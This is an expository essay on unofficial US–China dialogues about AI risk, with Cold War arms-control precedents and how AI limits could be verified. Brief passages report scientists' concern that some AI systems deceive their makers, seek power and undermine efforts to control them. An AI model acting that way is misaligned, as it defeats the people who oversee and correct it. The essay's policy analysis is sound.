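Some groups present their conclusions to officials in person, and some participants speak to legislators. In April 2026, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spoke at a Capitol Hill meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Both had signed statements by the scientists' group.

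### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs the meetings with local partners. The table draws on IDAIS's own record, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, and on Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which reproduces the latest statement.

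| Place | Date | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines that AI development must not cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Treating AI safety as a "global public good", with joint plans for emergencies |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Proof from developers that people can control their systems |
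| London | April 2026 | Joint efforts to stop terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyber and biological attacks |

The Beijing meeting produced the best-known proposal. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, signed it, as did the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. The next day they took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers.

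These red lines are more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration because they describe what a machine must not be able to do, but they are still hard to apply. For example, an AI agent that runs a business has to acquire money and customers, and someone would have to decide when that becomes seeking power.

In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. They wanted developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines, and they wanted more research into how countries could verify each other's claims. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the statement and compares the meetings to the Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists. It also includes a suggestion that states open their markets only to developers who meet global standards. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the group on the second day to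 discuss how governments might act on these proposals.

By the time they met in Shanghai, the scientists thought that some AI systems could already undermine their makers' efforts to control them, and tended to do so. Sixteen months earlier, they had proposed red lines that included not building systems that deceive their creators, but no government had adopted them. The signatories in Shanghai included a researcher from Anthropic, a founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and two staff members of a research academy linked to China's industry ministry. The group again presented its statement to senior Chinese officials.

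The London meeting, at the Royal Society, focused on a more immediate danger. The scientists expected that within a year groups with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put this agreement in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also called for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders to stop people from buying the parts of a dangerous virus.

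Scott Bessent focused on the same target a month later, when he announced his protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". There is no public evidence that he got the idea from the scientists, and the spread of AI-assisted hacking was reason enough on its own.

### Definitions, memos and war games

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had a narrower purpose. In 2018, Meserole and his colleagues worried that the United States and China were each building up military AI without knowing what the other intended. They thought rules might start between the two leading powers and spread from there, as some nuclear rules had. The first round took place in October 2019, and there had been 14 by June 2026, according to CISS's count in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

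Early on, each team wrote memos for the other about how AI can fail. Meserole considered these among the most useful things the group did. If American planners believe that China's army doesn't understand AI's weaknesses, they may expect it to deploy unsafe systems quickly, and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. A competent Chinese memo on those weaknesses gives them less excuse to do so.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution designed scenarios and war games for the group, covering AI-enabled disinformation, the accidental use of AI-enabled weapons, and the risk of nuclear escalation. She wrote the accidents so that players could not tell which country had caused them, and at some meetings she put Americans and Chinese on the same team. Sometimes the Chinese side chose the scenario. The two sides' different choices showed which dangers each feared most.

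The group's most visible product is its glossary, which sets the two governments' published definitions side by side. It is often described as a shared glossary, but the two teams did not negotiate common definitions. They began in Munich in February 2024 with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", and published the glossary that August. A year after the first Munich session, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

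Comparing definitions is slow work, but official talks suffer without it. China calls an autonomous weapon unacceptable only if it meets five conditions at once, so an American who hears China condemn such weapons could easily overestimate what China is offering. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, said the exercise was valuable because it made the two sides explain why their definitions differ.

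Tsinghua CISS has used the same method with Europeans, holding four rounds of dialogue on AI and international security with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation, in 2024 and 2025. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, planned a third US–China meeting for about October 2026 on preventing the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons (NTI, 2026).

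### Did the dialogue shape the Lima statement?

In April 2024, Brookings reported that the two teams agreed that humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Seven months later, Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same thing in Lima. Kahl said the group was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not claim credit for it. Forrest went further and attributed the progress to the glossary. That seems unlikely, since none of the glossary's six initial terms concerns nuclear command.

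US support for the statement can be explained without Brookings, which leaves only China's change of mind to explain. The United States had already made human control its policy in 2022. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), the China specialist Bonnie Glaser told reporters about a week before the California summit of November 2023 that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with Beijing.

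China declined to endorse a similar passage at the Seoul military summit in September 2024, after the experts had published both their consensus and their glossary. Something else must have changed in the following two months, even if the experts' work helped. Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) instead credits the official talks in Geneva. But Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called those talks "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

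The wording gives the Brookings group a slightly better claim. Like the presidents, the experts mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than the 2022 American policy. Chinese officials may have accepted a formula their own scholars had already tried out, or two cautious governments may have settled on the least they could say.

The evidence of influence is weak. No official from either government is known to have said publicly that the dialogue changed the text. The experts probably made it easier for Beijing to agree, because Chinese officials could learn in advance what Americans meant by human control and what they would ask for next.

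### What 44 documents have in common

Experts can also choose topics for these dialogues by comparing what the two countries have written for their own people. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) draws on 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. It sensibly leaves out international declarations, in which governments have more reason to be polite.

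They read each document in its original language and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. They then graded the overlap between the two countries as "strong" if most or all of the passages matched, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

On risks, they found strong overlap on users knowing too little about the systems they deal with and on systems failing to work as they should. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and two other risks, and weak on privacy. On governance, both countries strongly favoured using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of interested parties. Their agreement was moderate on testing and outside audits, and weak on legal liability.

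The strong results are less encouraging than they sound because every government wants AI to be reliable, and agreeing on that requires no concessions. The dangers that worry diplomats most fall into the moderate group because the two countries approach them differently. One Chinese test of AI models listed hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. The question in American documents was whether a model would help someone make a weapon they could not otherwise make. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to name a poison and still fail the American one.

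The study has several limitations. The researchers gathered the texts in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch. Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, featured heavily. Two authors graded each area separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, but the team did not formally measure how consistently its members coded the passages. Another team might have drawn the line between moderate and weak elsewhere. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding topics for dialogue.

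Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals, and leave newer ideas about governance to unofficial groups. They acknowledged that areas of agreement are not necessarily where talks would do the most good.

### Four risks that "nobody disputes"

In July 2026, GCSP, a centre in Geneva that trains diplomats and military officers, published *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The paper draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group and argues that governments are coming to agree on four extreme dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It also finds growing agreement on which models need extra scrutiny, on testing them before release, and on reporting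 serious incidents.

One of its examples is Bessent's protocol, which it treats as a sign that even Washington and Beijing agree. But as of May 2026, only Bessent had described the protocol's purpose. Concordia AI noted that the official Chinese announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover. The example was therefore good evidence of what the American government wanted, but not of agreement between the two governments.

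Manipulation also may not belong on a list of undisputed risks. Siddiqui and colleagues found little recognition in Chinese documents that AI's persuasiveness might be dangerous. Beijing has long regulated algorithms that could mobilise the public, so it does fear some forms of mass persuasion. But it may be concerned mainly with threats to its own rule, whereas American developers worry about AI that can persuade anyone to believe or do anything.

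The evidence for loss of control as common ground is better than the article suggests. The article calls it the most debated of the four. But in the same month, Xi Jinping urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the American research institute MIRI.

The article's argument about shared rules is weaker than its argument about shared fears, since governments could fear the same disaster and still want very different obligations. Several of its examples of testing come from organisations other than governments: a Shanghai laboratory working with Concordia AI, and the Emirati company G42. The American testing scheme is voluntary and explicitly rejects licensing. The article proposes that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours, as New York requires, but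 the existing Californian and Chinese deadlines differ widely.

### Can Chinese participants speak freely?

Critics of these dialogues doubt that a Chinese scholar can say anything the Communist Party would dislike. Participants' public statements give some support to this view. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, wrote in 2026 that Washington needed "a shift in mindset" and that China had repeatedly shown its openness to dialogue. Her essay contains no comparable criticism of Beijing. At the 2025 Brookings event, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies made a claim that a government spokesman might also make, that China was holding back from an arms race in military AI.

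The Chinese participants don't always repeat an official line, though. At the same event, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to machines as capable as people, and Xiao replied that Chinese scientists were fiercely divided on the question. The London statement is stronger evidence, because Yao and Zhang signed its recommendation that developers delay the release of some powerful models, especially those that anyone can download. Three months later, Xi called on countries to encourage open-source AI (People's Daily, 2026). The two positions can be reconciled, since the scientists did not want to ban open models, but they were clearly not just repeating the official line.

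A scholar who carries the state's message can still be useful if the Americans recognise the message as the state's. Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that a "green light from the top in China" matters a great deal for official talks. In unofficial talks, participants with close ties to Beijing can pass on ideas but may be guarded, while independent scientists may be franker but have nobody to pass the ideas to. IDAIS and CISS both include a mix of the two, which seems the best available compromise.

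Unofficial dialogues can be unequal even when everyone is honest. Schneider pointed out that the United States had published its policies on military AI and that her group was still waiting for similar documents from China. American participants could discuss their government's published policies, while Chinese participants had to explain a position their government had not made public.

### Cooperation at no cost, and the risk of leaks

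Critics also complain that a government can gain a reputation for responsibility by letting its scientists attend conferences. The Chinese officials who welcomed the Beijing red lines gave up nothing. In 2024, a Chinese committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues don't explain the removal, but it shows why it is useful to look at a country's rules as well as its officials' enthusiasm.

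Edelman replies that the Brookings dialogue is based on mutual interest and does not require trust. Hass adds that progress is "very jagged", with a sudden advance after several meetings that seem to achieve nothing. This is believable but hard to disprove, because a supporter can always say that the advance is still to come. The better defence is that the talks take a few dozen people only a few days a year, and the main risk is that outsiders mistake a scientists' statement for a government's promise.

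Leaks could do more harm. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, warns that such meetings could reveal a country's progress on AI with military uses, which its government may have good reason to hide. The glossary carries little of this risk because it relies on published definitions. A memo on how AI fails could help a rival build a more reliable weapon, though one purpose of the memos was to make accidents less likely on both sides.

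War games deserve the most care. A former senior official who plays through a crisis may reveal how people in Washington think under pressure, even without disclosing any secrets. Schneider's use of fictional accidents and mixed teams probably reduces this danger, since nobody has to act out their own country's war plan. Scientists from leading AI companies pose a different risk. A casual answer over dinner about how to train a model could be more useful to a competitor than anything in the final statement.

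## The Soviet precedent: what talks achieved and whether autocracies keep agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for more than thirty years, through several wars and changes of leader. The American and Chinese talks on AI are too recent to show whether such agreements last, but the Soviet talks are over, and researchers have since read some of the papers of the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union.

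### The hotline of 1963

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Their leaders negotiated partly by letter, and American officials needed more than 12 hours to process a message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013).

The idea of a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders predated the Cuban missile crisis. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces the discussions to 1954, and in early 1962 both governments submitted draft treaties that included rapid communication between leaders. But those drafts were plans for general and complete disarmament, which neither side expected soon. After the crisis, the two governments dealt with the link separately, and they signed an agreement eight months later, on 20 June 1963. Each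 promised to keep the line working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, according to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963).

Kennedy (1963) called the hotline agreement "a limited but practical step forward". The hotline used teletype machines, not a red telephone, and its messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki (Smithsonian Magazine, *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*, 2013). Written messages gave translators time to get the words right, and operators tested the line every hour. The hotline opened ten weeks after the signing, about as long as Washington and Beijing have now had to open their AI incident channel.

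During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. Leaders used it again in the war of 1973, and the two governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988, according to Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). Nobody can prove that the hotline prevented a war, but the three agreements to improve it suggest that both governments found it useful.

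Leaders could still lie over the hotline. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed the head of that government.

### Locks for the other side's weapons

By 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons in several NATO countries, and members of Congress who toured the bases were alarmed at how easily a foreign soldier might seize or use one. In 1962 Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit the weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code held by higher commanders.

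American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too, because a launch by a rogue Soviet officer could kill millions of Americans. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962, months after Kennedy's order. Soviet officials could read the speech without having to ask the Americans for information.

The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how much the American hints contributed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep the weapons out of their officers' control. The locks proved useful in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left thousands of warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

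Jeffrey Ding studied this case and later American decisions about Russia, China and Pakistan, and found that rivals need close contact and trust to share complex safety technology. The first locks were separate from the rest of the weapon, but engineers built later ones deep inside the warhead, so explaining them meant discussing how the warhead worked. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on warhead safety in the 1990s, after they had got to know each other. In the same decade, the US government turned down a Chinese request for help with locks because it feared revealing too much.

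RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes two lessons from the case. Contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later, when the need is more urgent. But the United States should probably discuss matters such as incident reporting rather than technical subjects, to avoid helping China build more capable AI. These lessons conflict to some extent, because experts who discuss only procedures will not get much of the shared technical experience that Ding thinks complex cooperation requires.

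American and Chinese nuclear specialists once had some of that experience. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that both governments sought scientific cooperation after their political opening in the early 1970s, and that it soon extended to nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed the official work, although experts met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

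### Pugwash and two treaties

In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the Pugwash conferences have continued since. The scientists attended as individuals, but several of the Americans advised presidents, and the Soviet participants could report to their leaders.

Their first contribution was to the talks on banning nuclear tests. Other countries could detect explosions in the air from far away, but an underground test could look like an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspections, which the Soviet government regarded as spying. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory. Khrushchev offered to accept three detectors and two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted at least seven inspections.

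In the summer of 1963 the governments gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and banned all the others. The treaty succeeded because it left out the one kind of test that nobody could reliably monitor from abroad. It did not provide for the scientists' detectors, though these had helped to narrow the dispute. The governments also promised to work towards further agreements (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

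Pugwash probably had more influence on missile defence. At a conference in 1964, American scientists argued that missile defences would make both countries less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Most of the Soviet participants disagreed, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Lyndon Johnson that defensive weapons were not the problem. Yet in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

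The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists a good deal of credit for the Soviet change of mind, which took eight years. But Soviet engineers had also learned that their own system around Moscow could not stop a large attack, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American system that might have worked better. Both explanations are plausible. The American programme gave Soviet leaders a reason to want a limit, and they could justify it with the respectable argument the scientists had given them.

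### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but it did not enter into force until 1990. The official reason for the delay was that the United States could not measure Soviet explosions well enough.

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, argue that this was largely an excuse. Both supported a complete test ban, and Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for one. Their view of the motives is therefore not neutral, but their account of the measurements is hard to dismiss.

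Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the waves it sends through the ground. They use a formula of the form

M = A + B log *q* + correction,

where M is the strength of the waves, *q* is the explosion's size in kilotons, and A and B come from earlier tests of known size. The correction allows for differences in rock. Hot rock under the American test site in Nevada weakens the waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through. A Soviet explosion therefore looked bigger than an American one of the same size. The Americans had seen this at home in 1965, when an 80-kiloton test in Alaska came out as 300 kilotons by the Nevada formula.

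From 1977 the US Air Force's monitoring centre used a correction about half as large as the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. This made several legal tests look illegal, and the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine found that, with the best correction, all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter that seismologists would expect if none had exceeded the limit.

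President Ronald Reagan preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. They estimate the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortens. The method only works if foreign engineers can visit the site beforehand, and a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

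Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, was willing to let them in. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, weapons specialists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats and proposed that each side measure one of the other's explosions. The two countries did so in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The American test cost $25 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* quotes an American participant as saying "we have never seen Soviet yields before".

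The first test embarrassed its American hosts because CORRTEX measured their explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. To defend the test as legal, American officials had to argue that a reading slightly above 150 did not prove a violation, much as the Soviet government had been arguing for years.

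The White House said the experiments had shown the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of its method (Reagan Library, 1988). The two countries then completed new verification rules, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the personal contact with American nuclear physicists mattered more than the procedures. Many of the laboratories involved worked together in the 1990s to protect Russian nuclear material from theft.

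By the time of the experiment, the Soviet government was not very reluctant to allow monitoring. In 1979 the United States had proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet government accepted within months. By then the Americans had backed out, because the equipment fell under their new restrictions on technology exports after the invasion of Afghanistan. Van der Vink and Paine also quote a former Pentagon official who said that some colleagues liked CORRTEX because arguing about it would delay a complete ban. Joint technical work resolved the dispute once both leaders wanted an agreement.

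### A treaty the Soviet Union broke from the start

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, and the Soviet government dropped its opposition in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for inspections. More than 70 countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

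*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme a few months before the signing. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents, along with bombs and spray tanks to deliver them.

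The original order is still secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that was part of the programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) suggests that biologists helped bring about the programme. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and they could get money for genetic engineering by promising the army better weapons.

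Until 1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the United States still had a secret biological programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, but Leitenberg, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception did not affect the decision.

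Nobody could check compliance. The convention created no inspectors, and a country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Concealment was also easy, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons, and the convention allows work on dangerous germs for medicine and defence.

Even an accident did not settle the matter. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some respected Western scientists found this credible. Foreign researchers could not visit until 1992. They then established that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

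The director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders, ministers and diplomats then raised the weapons programme with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it each time he was asked. One of its managers later recalled delivering a written denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov replied that he knew "none of what is written here is true", according to University of Maryland (2013).

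Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the breach in 1992 and promised to end the programme. Russia agreed that September to open its military biological sites to visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. As of 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

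The Soviet government behaved differently when others could see what it was doing. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government made excuses for six years, then admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Under the 1987 missile treaty, which allowed inspections, it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles.

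### How much checking is enough

A government deciding whether to cheat can compare what it would gain with what it would lose. Let G be its gain if nobody catches it, L its loss if somebody does, and *p* the chance of being caught. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − *p*)G − *p*L.

If keeping the agreement is worth zero, cheating does not pay when this figure is negative, which means when

*p* > G/(G + L).

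If G is 10 and L is 30, *p* must exceed 10/40, or 0.25. Inspectors can therefore miss most breaches and still deter a government that makes this calculation. The table shows how the requirement changes.

| | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Cheating could win a decisive advantage | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Other governments would barely react | 10 | 2 | 83% |

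The Biological Weapons Convention gave the Soviet Union little reason to fear detection, and the Soviet Union lost little when it was caught. After a defector revealed Soviet violations, the United States and Britain protested mostly in private, because they also wanted Gorbachev's help with German reunification and arms control.

The longer a secret programme runs, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If they have a 10% chance each year, their chance of finding it within three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is just enough to deter a government in the ordinary case. Within ten years, it is 65%. A government that needs only a few months of secrecy is much harder to deter.

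False alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability *f*, and the state then suffers the same loss L. Keeping the agreement is now worth −*f*L instead of zero, so *p* has to exceed (G + *f*L)/(G + L). In the ordinary case, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the requirement from 25% to about 33%, and a rate of 50% raises it to about 63%.

The threshold treaty limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American seismologists thought that 95% of their estimates of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If Washington had treated every reading above 150 as a violation, it would have wrongly flagged half of all tests exactly at the limit. The negotiators had foreseen this, and allowed each side one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Large violations were easier to detect, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance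 in 40 of registering as 150 or lower.

Better measurement can reduce both kinds of error. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that combining two independent methods would narrow the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to about 1.6, and adding a third would narrow it to 1.5.

### What inspectors could see of AI

Limits on AI are harder to verify than the limits on missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated. Satellites can count missile silos, and a missile has to be tested in the open to be reliable, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes and store almost anywhere. The computers that run an ordinary chatbot can also train a dangerous system, so finding the computers does not show what they are being used for. Inspectors could test a model, but its owner might give them a weaker one. As researchers find more efficient methods, developers need less hardware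 to reach a given level of ability, so a limit on hardware gradually becomes less effective.

Large chip clusters are easier to detect. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small city. It needs power lines, transformers and cooling equipment that satellites can see, and very few companies can supply the chips. A government could probably hide a few hundred chips in an office building, but it would struggle to hide 100,000.

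AI hardware therefore poses a verification problem like that of missiles, while AI software is closer to germ weapons. An agreement to limit or register the largest clusters might reach the 25% chance of detection in the ordinary case. A promise not to pursue a certain line of research would be little easier to check than the work inside a Soviet vaccine factory. A limit on how owners use a large cluster would fall between these in difficulty, and checking it would require access to records or special devices on the chips. Joint research on verification could help with such a limit, as it did in 1988, though CORRTEX had already worked in Nevada before the Soviet scientists saw it. Governments might also split a forbidden training run among many smaller sites if they accepted slower progress.

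The chance of detection needed to deter cheating also depends on what leaders think they would gain by it. A government that thinks the first very powerful AI would give it lasting control over its rivals falls in the table's second row at best, and satellites alone would probably not deter it.

### Which autocracies cooperate

A government that fears its own people may still keep its agreements with other countries. The political scientists Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez studied news reports of dealings between governments from 1990 to 2004 and found that one-party states cooperate more than other autocracies, such as military regimes and personal dictatorships. They argue that this is because one-party leaders have to answer to senior colleagues, cannot easily reverse policy alone, and make decisions in a way that foreigners can partly follow.

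Jessica Weeks argued that a party committee or a ruling family can punish an autocrat who bluffs, provided the leader does not personally control the secret police and senior appointments. The Soviet elite removed Khrushchev in 1964, for instance, after the plotters had won over the KGB. Scholars had previously assumed that threats from democracies were more believable because voters can punish a leader who backs down.

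Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999, on the assumption that a country facing a believable threat is less likely to respond with force or threats of its own.

| Government making the threat | Estimated chance that the target resisted |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | 27% |
| One-party state | 27% |
| Monarchy in which the ruling family shares power | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
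| New democracy | 44% |
| Personal dictatorship | 48% |

Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out in 2012 that many of the disputes in data like these involved no clear threat. When they looked only at explicit demands backed by force, democracies had no advantage. That supports Weeks in part, but it casts doubt on using the data to rank any type of government. Carrying out a threat is also different from keeping a promise, and a party elite that would punish a leader for weakness might approve of secret cheating. The Soviet Union was a one-party state when it broke the Biological Weapons Convention.

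China is also a one-party state, but it may be moving towards personal rule. Xi Jinping abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has dismissed many of the country's top generals. If his colleagues can no longer restrain him, findings about one-party states are less useful for predicting what China will do.

Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that doves should make more successful peacemakers than hawks in autocracies, because an autocrat mainly needs to want peace, while a democratic leader often needs a tough reputation to persuade voters to accept it. Gorbachev fits this account, even though he lied about biological weapons. On this view, American negotiators should worry more about whether Xi wants an AI agreement than about whether he can win support for one at home.

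Autocrats can also have selfish reasons to keep agreements. *Cooperative Autocracies* (Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2018) found that treaties protecting foreign investors help autocrats stay in power more than they help democratic leaders, because the treaties improve the investment climate more in autocracies. An agreement on AI safety brings in no investors, so any similar reward would have to come from something attached to it, such as access to chips.

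### Are democracies more reliable?

Research on alliances offers the most direct comparison, since a war shows whether a state keeps its promise. Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues found that states had honoured their alliances about three-quarters of the time when war came. In a later study, Leeds found that democracies were less likely than autocracies to break them. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found nearly the opposite in 2004, that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's defence. They thought this was because majorities and governments keep changing.

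In 2009 Leeds, Mattes and Jeremy Vogel examined that explanation directly. They found that autocracies become more likely to break an alliance when a new leader relies on different supporters from the last one, but democracies do not. Their data end in 1989, so the study cannot show whether this is still true of the United States.

Since then, democracies have left several important agreements. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Russia had already broken the missile treaty when the United States left it, but international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal before Trump abandoned it. In 2001 the United States also rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological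 Weapons Convention.

Leaving a treaty openly is better than secretly violating it, because the other parties know and can respond. Most of these treaties allowed members to leave after giving notice. But a Chinese official deciding whether to accept limits on AI would want to know how long the United States will accept them too, and a lawful US exit after the next election could hurt China as much as a breach. Autocracies also leave treaties openly, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

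Comparing how often states comply can also mislead because states choose which agreements to sign. Meyer and Hammerschmidt (2021), in *A Pledged Community?*, note that democracies usually avoid signing agreements with autocracies, which they regard as less reliable. The agreements that do exist may therefore be unusually easy to keep. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more broadly in 1996 that states mostly comply with treaties because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway.

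As far as the evidence shows, the United States and the Soviet Union kept to the threshold treaty, after making sure that it would restrict them little. Nixon's arms control director recommended limiting tests to 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100, and his defence secretary insisted on 150. The limit also did not apply until 1976, so both countries had nearly two years to test bigger warheads. The American ones were two to seven times over the coming limit.

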